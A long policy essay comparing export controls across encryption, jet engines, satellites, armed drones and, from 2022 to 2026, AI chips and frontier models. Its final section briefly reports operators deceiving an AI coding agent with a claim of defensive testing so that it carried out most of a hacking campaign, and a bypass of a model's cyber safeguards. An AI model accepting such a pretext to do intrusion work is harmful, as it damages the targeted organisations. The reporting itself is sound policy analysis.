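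The government had more success with products. In 1992 it agreed to approve exports quickly if they used certain methods with keys of 40 bits or fewer. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for Americans was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting the weaker one, so most companies sold weak encryption to everybody. Export rules thus limited encryption inside the United States, where the government had no power to restrict it directly.

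Individuals could spread encryption without selling products. Phil Zimmermann's free email encryption program, PGP, appeared in 1991 with keys far longer than export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad. A grand jury investigated him for more than a year before the case was dropped without explanation. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government did not object. In another case, officials let a textbook with encryption code leave the country but refused a licence for a disk containing the same code.

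The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes First Amendment challenges to the controls. A federal appeals panel sided with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before it could do so. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question, so the courts put pressure on the controls but did not end them.

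The government also tried to permit strong encryption while keeping its own access. In 1993 it introduced the Clipper chip, an 80-bit system whose keys the government could obtain. Hardly anyone bought it. In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they planned to add key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a customer's key. Foreign competitors told customers that every American product had a back door.

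### Counting the foreign products

Opponents of the controls tried to show that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey partly funded by an industry lobby group, found 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used methods stronger than the 56-bit American standard. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average. They also cited the German company Brokat, which had won half of the European market for internet banking software by offering stronger encryption than American browsers could.

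A count of products is a poor measure of how many people use them. Hoffman and colleagues also summarise a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated world markets. Customers could not easily tell how strong a product was, so a foreign product labelled as strong could win a sale even if it was weaker than advertised. Both findings can be true, because a determined buyer could get strong encryption anywhere, but most people used whatever came with their software, which was American and had weak encryption.

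In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would drop most of the restrictions, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could sell retail products of any key length to most of the world after a single review. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still required a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption sold to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern.

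### What the United States gained, and what its agencies lost

American companies could now put the same strong encryption in every copy of a browser or operating system, and banks and shops abroad could rely on it. Online commerce was already growing fast, so the change can explain only part of its later growth. The change also removed a reason to buy from firms like Brokat, and American software kept its lead.

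Police and intelligence agencies had warned of serious harm. Louis Freeh, the FBI director, told Congress that unbreakable encryption would protect terrorists and drug traffickers from wiretaps. The NSA had a different problem because it collects traffic in bulk. Diffie and Landau explain that its equipment has to determine in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording. An encrypted message stands out when few people encrypt, but if everyone does, even weak encryption can fill the agency's storage with material it cannot sort.

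The harm to police was slow to appear. In 2001 the federal courts began counting wiretaps that encryption defeated, but they reported none until 2012, when they reported four. Judges authorised nearly 3,400 wiretaps that year. The count may understate the harm, because police may have avoided wiretaps that they expected to fail. The problem also grew later, when phones and messaging services began to encrypt by default.

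The agencies found other ways to get information. Police took data from companies or seized devices. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 show that the agency was spending about $250 million a year on projects that included influencing the design of commercial products. The NSA also broke into computers to read messages before encryption or after decryption. Breaking into a computer takes more effort per target than listening to a cable, so encryption did limit the agencies, mostly in bulk collection.

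### An open contest for the next standard

The American government was still restricting encryption exports when it asked cryptographers around the world to help design its next standard. The existing standard, the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), dated from 1977. The NSA had secretly influenced its design, and many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness for more than a decade before learning that the agency's changes had made DES more resistant to one kind of attack.

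In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited anyone to submit a design for a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Designs had to be public and free to use, with keys of at least 128 bits. NIST accepted fifteen candidates from twelve countries in 1998. The rival teams then tried to break each other's designs and published the results, and NIST cut the list to five in 1999. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, for its combination of security, speed and simplicity. Rijndael became the standard in November 2001, and in 2003 the United States approved it for its own top-secret information.

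The United States gave up any chance of a secret advantage in the cipher. In return it got a design that the best foreign experts had publicly tried to break, and companies around the world adopted the cipher without needing to trust the US government. China and Russia still have their own standards for official use, so openness did not win over rivals that wanted independence. NIST later lost some trust by endorsing a random-number generator, a component used to make keys, that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers suspected a back door, and NIST withdrew the generator after the Snowden leaks.

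### What a delay is worth

Supporters of the controls can accept nearly all of this history and still argue that a restriction need not last for ever to be worthwhile. Britain's bans made foreign mills pay more for decades, when Lancashire's lead was most valuable. American rules left most of the world's ordinary software with weak encryption through the 1990s, as the internet was spreading. Terrorists could download PGP, but many officials, companies and criminals did not bother, and the NSA could go on reading their messages. On this view, widespread evasion does not prove that the controls failed, because an intelligence agency still learns a great deal from people who take no precautions.

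This is a good argument for some years of each restriction, but a delay becomes less useful as others catch up, and it does more harm to the country's own industry. In 1950 American companies lost little from encryption controls because they had few foreign customers for encryption. By the late 1990s foreign firms were using the rules in their advertising, and RSA, a leading American encryption company, had acquired a Japanese subsidiary that the rules did not cover, according to Computerwoche. Gladstone told Parliament that if his bill had a fault, it was that it came too late. The Belgian machine industry had grown up partly because of the ban. A government should therefore ask each year what another year of delay will bring, not whether the restriction was right when it began.

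The answer also depends on how the technology spreads. A smuggled spinning machine had to cross the sea in pieces, and someone at the other end had to know how to assemble it. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the failure of the encryption controls partly to how cheaply people can copy software, and they see the same problem with open-weight AI models. Once PGP was online, the controls could slow only the companies that obeyed them.

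The controls also left weaknesses that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys that 1990s export rules had required. An attacker could trick some browsers into using one, then break it with about $100 of rented computing power. American government sites were among those at risk.

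## Selling under commercial pressure: jet engines, satellites and armed drones

American software companies pushed hardest to end encryption controls when foreign firms could already sell the same products. But exporters also push to sell when they are far ahead and the buyer is a rival, and governments have often failed to tell the two situations apart. In 1946 Britain agreed to sell its best jet engine to the Soviet Union, and British and allied forces later faced fighters powered by copies of it in the Korean War. In the late 1990s the United States tightened its satellite export rules because of concerns about China and lost orders from Canada. It also refused to sell armed drones to friendly governments, which then bought them from China.

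### British engines for the Soviet Union

The Rolls-Royce Nene first ran in October 1944 and was then the most powerful jet engine in the world. In the spring of 1946 Moscow ordered a batch of Nenes and smaller Derwents without first making even an informal inquiry. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the order came with a warning that a refusal would damage relations and end any hope of buying Soviet timber, which Britain badly needed.

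Clement Attlee's government was deep in debt and had offered to sell any Royal Air Force aircraft to any country with the cash. The Air Ministry did not object to selling jet engines to the Soviet Union. It reported that Rolls-Royce, which was already working on more powerful engines, was confident of keeping "several steps ahead" of any buyer. American chipmakers would later make a similar argument about China. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, who said "How mad we are!" at one meeting, warned that the Soviets might be making copies within three to five years.

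The junior supply minister Toby Low told Parliament that Attlee's ministers had classified the manufacturing rights as secret in July 1946 and never sold them (Hansard (1953)). They also held back the export licence for the engines for several months on security grounds, but approved it that autumn under Soviet pressure. The supply minister of the day said that Rolls-Royce got permission to sell ten Nenes in September 1946 and fifteen more in March 1947 (Hansard (1948)). With 30 Derwents, that made 55 engines. His department explained that a refusal would have gone against "the general export policy prevailing at the time", according to Hansard.

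It is unclear whether Moscow promised not to use the engines for weapons. Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West* says that Attlee obtained a solemn promise of civilian use and offered a production licence. The licence offer conflicts with Low's account. Ministers who faced hostile questions about the sale in November 1948 and March 1951 did not mention a promise, though it would have helped them. They said only that the engines were no longer on the secret list. Britain had no means of checking whether Moscow kept any such promise.

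### The copy

Britain had tried to sell the engines without sharing how to make them. According to *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman, 2020), a Polish enthusiast's history, the Soviet leadership secretly decided in February 1947 to copy both models, before most of the engines had arrived. Soviet engineers could measure every part, but they could not learn from measurements how to make the metal in the turbine blades. Rolls-Royce used Nimonic 80, a nickel-chromium alloy that resists creep (the slow stretching of hot metal under load), while the Soviet substitute stretched. Factories rejected more than 30% of the blades they cast for the Derwent copy, which did not pass its 100-hour test until September 1948.

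The sale's defenders relied on this tacit knowledge. George Wigg, a Labour member, told the Commons in 1953 that engineers of high reputation all agreed the real secret was the know-how, and that a buyer could not get it even with the engine in hand. They were right that the missing know-how made the copies worse, since early Soviet engines wore out quickly. But the engines still powered fighters, and the Soviet Union could build enough to replace them often.

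A prototype of the MiG-15 fighter flew with a Nene engine at the end of December 1947. Britain banned engine exports to the Soviet Union in March 1948, two months after the last delivery. By October 1949 the aircraft had reached Soviet squadrons, and Soviet factories were mass-producing an almost exact copy of the engine.

From November 1950, American pilots met the MiG-15 over Korea. It was about 100 miles an hour faster in level flight than the F-80, the American jet already in use there. On one day in October 1951, MiGs shot down six of nine B-29 bombers, and from November the B-29s flew only at night. The newer F-86 could match the MiG. A revised American count gives the F-86 about seven victories for each loss, but in 1951, when many opposing pilots were Soviet veterans of the Second World War, the ratio was about 1.4 to 1. Some American aircraft also had Nene engines, which Pratt &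 Whitney built under licence for the US Navy's Panther fighter.

### How much time the sale saved

Low estimated that Britain had led the Soviet Union in jet engines by about five years in 1946, and that the sale had cut the lead by about two years. He was a Conservative attacking a Labour decision, and he did not explain the figures. The industry's evidence was no more neutral. A Labour member said aircraft manufacturers had told a parliamentary committee that the sale gave away no technical secrets.

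Soviet work on other engines offers some check on how much time the Nene sale saved. The Soviet Union had captured German engines, but the pair in its MiG-9 fighter was too weak for the MiG-15's specification, and a home-designed engine, the Lyulka TR-1, had failed. But in May 1954 Soviet bombers flew over Red Square with engines that looked more powerful than Britain's newest, the Avon. These engines used axial flow, in which air passes straight through the engine, so they were not copies of the Nene. The Soviet Union had therefore caught up with the leading engine makers by its own route within five years of putting the Nene copy into mass production. The sale can't have saved it more than those five years, and two years is plausible.

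Wigg suggested that the Nene might have distracted Soviet engineers from the more promising German axial designs. Low had found no evidence of this, and asked why the Soviets would have used the Nene if they had something better.

The two years mattered because of the Korean War. If the MiG-15 had reached squadrons in October 1951 instead of October 1949, American bombers would have faced much weaker opposition for the first year of the air war there. As Wigg said, nobody in 1946 could have foreseen that war. But Bevin had foreseen that the Soviet Union would copy the engine, and Churchill had given his "iron curtain" speech that March.

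In return, Britain got payment for 55 engines and perhaps some timber. The government never told Parliament the price. Relations with Moscow got worse anyway. The sale also damaged American trust in Britain, and the US under secretary of state, Robert Lovett, told the British ambassador that it was unwise and unnecessary.

That distrust affected Britain's next attempt to profit from jet engines. In 1952 it had the world's first jet airliner, the Comet, and wanted to export a version with Avon engines. American officials feared that Soviet agents would get at the engines through careless foreign airlines. Churchill's cabinet proposed that British technicians do all scheduled maintenance on British territory for the first 18 months, and that no Comet fly over Communist countries. The Americans were not satisfied, though one of their negotiators admitted privately that he was under pressure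 from American aircraft makers, who had no jetliner to sell. British ministers decided to go ahead with exports, but a series of crashes grounded the Comet in 1954. *The Surly Bonds* (2005) concludes that these quarrels seriously impeded British aircraft makers.

### American satellites on Chinese rockets

American satellite makers wanted to use Chinese rockets because they were cheap and because, after the Challenger accident in 1986, the makers could no longer count on the space shuttle. A 1988 law allowed American satellites to fly on China's Long March rockets. According to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020), each launch after the Tiananmen Square killings needed a presidential waiver, and armed guards watched the satellite until lift-off. In the late 1990s the American company Iridium used Chinese rockets for 7 of the 21 launches that put up its first satellite network.

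The guards could protect the satellite, but they could not prevent a leak of technical information about the rocket. *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (2019) recounts how a Long March rocket carrying an Intelsat satellite crashed into a hillside soon after launch on 15 February 1996. An insurance broker then demanded a report on the cause before it would cover further launches. The Chinese launch company set up a review committee and invited engineers from Loral, which had built the satellite, and from Hughes, which had lost its own satellite on a Chinese rocket a year earlier. No American official took part. The export licences covered the satellites but not technical data about the rocket, and learning why space rockets fail can help a country keep its ballistic missiles reliable.

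In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, whose May 1999 report accused Hughes and Loral of improving the reliability of Chinese rockets without a licence. Hughes later settled with the government for $32 million and Loral for $20 million. The companies' reviews probably saved Chinese engineers months rather than years, because the engineers could not get insurance until they found the fault and so had a strong reason to find it themselves. After 1996, though, the Long March went more than a decade without a major failure, and it is not known how much American advice contributed to that record.

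In October 1998, before the report came out, Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's dual-use list back to the State Department's munitions list, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The change took effect in March 1999. Several members of Congress blamed the leak on President Clinton's 1996 decision to move satellites to the Commerce list. But the suspected breaches happened before that transfer was complete, and they involved rocket data that the companies had no permission to share under either system.

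The new rules applied to allies as much as to China. An American company needed a licence to send a satellite to Canada, and often needed separate licences to discuss its performance or make a bid. Anyone reselling a foreign satellite also needed American permission if it contained any part from the munitions list, however small. A German firm that used a piece of American plastic film brought the whole satellite under American control, but could avoid this by buying the film in Britain.

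### Did the rules cost America the market?

By most counts, the American share of satellite manufacturing then fell sharply. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports a drop from an average of 83% before 1999 to 50% a few years later. A 2007 government study, which Hoffner quotes, put the share at 63% in 1996–98 and 41% in 2002–05. The Satellite Industry Association told the Los Angeles Times in December 2000 that the share had fallen from 75% to 45% in under two years.

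Some buyers left American suppliers because of the rules. Arabsat had usually bought from Lockheed Martin, but in 2003 it ordered two satellites from the European firm Astrium, mainly because it feared licensing would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium. After the change, no Chinese operator ordered a satellite subject to the American rules, and at least six orders went to European and Israeli firms. China also developed its own satellite and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. The French company Alcatel began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite, one without controlled American parts, and its market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

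Hoffner thinks the rules get too much of the blame. His best argument is that the industry books revenue in the year of launch, usually three years or more after the order, so much of the fall in the early 2000s reflects satellites ordered before the rules changed. Alcatel's first ITAR-free satellite did not fly until April 2005. The dot-com collapse had meanwhile bankrupted two American companies, Iridium and Globalstar. By 2013 the American share was 69%, although the arms rules were still in force.

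He also points out that satellites had been on the munitions list for nearly all the years when American firms dominated. That argument is weaker, because the two departments had largely shared the licensing since 1992, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors. The State Department found that the most profitable of the supposedly ITAR-free satellites contained American parts whose suppliers had never applied for licences, and the company had abandoned the line by 2013.

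The lost orders from Arabsat and Telesat are better evidence than the market shares, because the customers' reasons are known. They support the claim that the industry lost some billions of dollars, but not that it collapsed. In a government survey, American companies estimated that they lost $2.35 billion in sales to licensing problems between 2003 and 2006, about 17% of their foreign sales. Breaking Defense reports that an industry association later claimed $21 billion in lost revenue from 1999 to 2009, but the association seems to have blamed the rules for the whole decline.

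In 2011 the State and Defense Departments concluded in a preliminary report that commercial communications satellites could leave the munitions list without threatening national security, subject to conditions (Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011)). Congress allowed this in a law signed in January 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014. In return, the ban on exports to China stayed, so no satellite or satellite part of American origin may go there, even inside a foreign satellite. Hoffner thinks this concession, together with shrinking defence budgets, did more to get the reform through than the ITAR-free satellites did.

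### Armed drones and a rule written for missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal agreement that seven governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, made in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, who apply it through their own export laws. Its strictest rule covers any unmanned vehicle that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. Members should sell such vehicles only rarely, under a "strong presumption of denial".

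When the Missile Technology Control Regime was set up in 1987, unmanned aircraft were, for practical purposes, either cruise missiles or practice targets. Twenty years later they also included the American MQ-9 Reaper, which carries about 1,700 kilograms, flies for more than 1,800 kilometres and returns to base. The regime treated the Reaper like a ballistic missile but did not cover the F-16 fighter, which carries more, because the F-16 has a pilot.

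Until 2015 the United States had sold armed drones only to Britain. It turned down or stalled requests from several friendly governments, including Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey. The missile rule was one reason. American officials also worried about how some of these governments would use the drones, and members of Congress objected in particular to sales to Turkey.

China, which does not belong to the regime, began exporting armed drones in about 2011. Its buyers included Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Iraq, Egypt, Nigeria and Jordan. The drones cost far less than a Reaper. Membership would not clearly have barred the sales, since even the larger Wing Loong II carries only about 480 kilograms. Some customers were disappointed, and by 2019 Jordan was trying to sell its Chinese drones.

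Turkey built its own armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2. It carries only about 150 kilograms, so Turkey, a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime since 1997, could export it freely. More than thirty countries have ordered it. Azerbaijan used it to destroy Armenian armour in 2020, and Ukraine used it against Russian columns in 2022. The TB2 at first relied on a Canadian camera to find targets. Canada suspended exports of the camera in October 2020 because of its use in Azerbaijan's war, and Turkey switched to a domestic one. Gallagher and colleagues noticed the same effect in their history of export controls, where attempts to deny countries a technology spurred them to develop it themselves.

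In 2020 Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann published a statistical study of which countries sought and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019, comparing the years before and after China began exporting them. Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. From 2011 to 2019 eighteen more countries obtained them, most from China. In that second period, non-democracies were roughly eight times as likely as democracies to obtain them, after allowing for factors such as wealth and security threats. There was no comparable gap before 2011.

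The timing fits the explanation that China supplied governments that others had refused. But eighteen countries is a small number, and other things changed after 2011. Civil wars broke out in Libya, Syria and Yemen, the technology got cheaper, and years of American strikes had shown what drones could do. The data also end just before Turkey's biggest sales, many of them to democracies such as Poland, so the gap between regime types may have narrowed since.

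American refusals to sell armed drones had some benefits. For about a decade, the United States and Israel were almost the only possible sellers, and while both held back, armed drones hardly spread. Refusing also kept the United States out of some deadly attacks. In January 2020 a missile from a Chinese-made drone killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli, and investigators concluded that the Emirates had been operating the drone. An American sale would have come with conditions on use, but conditions on American fighter jets did not prevent Saudi air strikes from killing civilians in Yemen.

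The United States loosened its drone export policy in steps. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they fell outside the strictest category. This included the Reaper, and in November the administration told Congress that it planned to sell eighteen to the Emirates for nearly $3 billion. The sale stalled under President Biden, and in December 2021 the Emirates suspended talks on the drones and fighter jets because of American conditions. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and decided to review exports of large drones the way it reviews exports of crewed military aircraft. The regime's threshold did not change, because members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them.

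The missile rule had therefore largely stopped being an obstacle by the start of 2026, but American drones still take years to arrive. India ordered 31 of the newest model in October 2024 and expects the first in 2029. By then some Middle Eastern governments will have been flying Chinese drones for about fifteen years.

### Who buys, who can copy and who else sells

Britain sold the Nene jet engine to both sides of the Cold War, and the results depended heavily on the buyer. It granted American, French, Canadian and Australian firms the manufacturing rights that it refused to Moscow, and none of these allies used the engine against Britain. British ministers were wrong to treat Moscow as an ordinary customer under a general export policy. Congress made the opposite mistake in 1998, when it applied to Canada a rule meant for China. The missile regime did not distinguish between allies and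 enemies. The satellite reform of 2014 was an improvement mainly because it treated them differently.

Whether a buyer can copy a product depends on the buyer's industry as well as on the product. The Soviet Union had aircraft factories, metallurgists and recent practice from copying the American B-29 bomber part by part. Jordan could not have copied a Reaper drone, so the main danger in selling it one would have been a crash or theft that put the drone or its wreckage in more capable hands. China never had the chance to take the satellites apart. The leak came from engineers who were trying to help, and a rule about rocket data already forbade what they did. Better supervision of launch campaigns would have dealt with the problem more directly than requiring licences for plastic film.

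The presence of another seller is the easiest of these conditions to get wrong, because it changes. In the earlier inequality, q was low for the Nene jet engine in 1946, because the only other country with comparable engines, the United States, was not going to sell them to Stalin. For armed drones, q was also low until about 2011 and then rose fast, but American policy took almost a decade to respond. For satellites, European makers were ready to take orders on the day the new rules took effect.

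Exporters benefit from claiming that a competitor will make the sale if they don't, or that they will stay ahead of any copy. Officials can check the first claim by asking for the competitor's name and a delivery date. The second is harder to judge because it can be true and still be misleading. Rolls-Royce did stay ahead, since its Avon was a better engine than the Nene. But the American pilots who met the MiG-15 in 1950, with its Soviet copy of the Nene, were flying the aircraft their air force already had.

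## How governments have restricted and shared AI since 2022

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, argues that its competitor Huawei will take any sale it loses in China, and that the chips it wants to sell there are a generation behind its best. Earlier exporters made the same two claims about jet engines and drones. American governments have accepted and rejected these claims several times since 2022. Their policy on AI models has been no steadier. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred all foreigners from two AI models, then lifted the ban within three weeks.

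### Chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for exporting the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. It intended to refuse most applications, mainly to slow China's progress in military AI. Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell just within the limits. The administration tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to meet the new ones. The administration also extended the rules to other countries from which chips might reach China. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists the remaining weaknesses, including smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies and the cost to American companies.

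In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to set global rules for AI chip exports. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, received preferential access. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy almost no chips. All other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import.

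The framework was also the first American rule to control the export of model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, unless the developer had published the weights. That many calculations would take 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips about two months at full theoretical speed.

The framework came close to the strategy that Winter-Levy calls control, but it put some allies, including Poland and Israel, in the middle tier. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allies in that tier were among its critics. In May 2025, two days before the main obligations were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework. It argued that the rules held back American innovation and damaged relations with countries in the middle tier. It did not write a replacement.

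In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI exports programme, which would back groups of companies that sell chips, data centres, models and applications together. The aim was for other countries to build on American technology before they built on China's. The department was still collecting advice on the design that November, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. One adviser, Dean Ball, wanted the programme to build on deals that companies were already making.

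The largest of those deals were in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates obtained a framework for an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. In return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, so a campus of that size could run around three million. The first approvals, in November 2025, covered far fewer chips. The Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

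Releasing chips in stages gives the United States a protection that Britain lacked when it sold the Nene, because a buyer that breaks the terms loses the next delivery. A host government could still seize the chips already delivered, but they would wear out and become outdated, which makes them less valuable to seize than a design.

Policy on sales to China changed direction more often. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with export rules. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, apparently to avoid that dependence.

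In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the proceeds. Under a rule issued in January 2026, officials review applications for such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and Nvidia may send China no more than half as many as it sells to American customers. Nvidia still could not sell China its newest chips. The payment resembles the export tax in Alekseev and Lin's model, but the rate in the model depends on how much of the value reaches the Chinese military, while Trump presented the 25% simply as a share for the United States.

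Members of Congress responded with bills to take some of these decisions away from the president. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location so officials can spot smuggling.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Chip controls were meant to limit what other countries could build. By 2026 American officials also worried about what foreigners could do with models American companies had already built. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests, and the agent carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. A few of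 the intrusions succeeded.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a far more capable model, Mythos, which had found serious weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The company at first gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which would determine the models covered by the process. The order stated that it did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

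A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards intended to block help with cyberattacks. Three days later, on 12 June, Lutnick ordered the company by letter to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that a hostile military's intelligence services might use.

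Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. In a statement that evening, it said it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In the evidence Anthropic had seen, the bypass consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses, which it said other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

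The government later gave more of its reasons. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), administration officials said that Amazon had raised concerns about the bypass and that Anthropic had not responded seriously. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the decision, because this kind of letter does not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

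If Anthropic described the bypass correctly, q in the earlier inequality was close to 1 for the weaknesses in that demonstration, and shutting out foreigners prevented almost no harm. The government may have feared something worse, such as a bypass that would unlock most of the model's abilities, which Anthropic expected somebody to find eventually. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, and Kessler described the government's evaluation only in general terms, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two accounts.

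The legal basis for treating access to Fable as an export was weak. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce officials treated remote use of software as something other than an export. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see the model's answers but never its weights. The government's best reply may be that access gradually gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. The essay doubts that a court would accept this, because the rules do not treat the theoretical possibility of extracting a technology as an export.

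Lutnick had also used a provision about the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia, to restrict people from every country, much as Congress had done with satellites in 1998. An American company with employees in Canada was one of the first to object, and it sued to overturn the order.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he exempted a list of approved organisations, and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), and he reserved the right to change it at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls. He said he based the decision on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts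 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Foreign users regained access to Fable the next day, with tighter safeguards.

### A voluntary review with unpublished rules

The episode changed how other developers treated the voluntary process. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a general release on 8 July. Later that month CNBC reported that the government now had to approve the lists of partners that received the most capable models early, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said that companies took part voluntarily. Kessler testified in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread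 if they did not follow the process.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline and showed it to selected companies, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its main contents, citing people briefed at the White House. The framework covers closed models with the most advanced capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and staff log everyone who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge.

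Supporters can argue for keeping the benchmark secret, because developers could use a published test of cyber abilities to stay just under the limit, and attackers could use it to learn what to look for. This argument does not justify keeping the review procedure secret. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the briefings. In August, several senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (US Senate, 2026) that reviews need public rules set by Congress, so that companies and their customers know what to expect.

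In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, objects that the president can now decide in secret who gets a model and when. It gives the example of a White House that lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election but not the other's. It accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model and that the June order may have been legitimate.

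### What allies were offered

European governments wanted Mythos because it could find security weaknesses in their own networks. Only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it at first. In early June Anthropic widened its partner programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*). Days later the American order cut off all foreign users, and the exemptions of 26 June went to American organisations. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

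NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. The organisers planned only brief references to AI in the closing statement. A former head of NATO's cyber policy explained that allies avoid formal discussion of subjects on which they disagree. US Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not push them away over access to models.

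A second dispute followed in September, with Britain, the ally that had the best access. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous abilities, and it had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep unreleased models from the institute because it wanted first to make sure that American systems were secure. This is a sensible reason for a short delay, since anyone who gets a strong new model early can look for weaknesses that the Americans have not yet fixed. The White House also gave a plainer reason, "because they're American companies," according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

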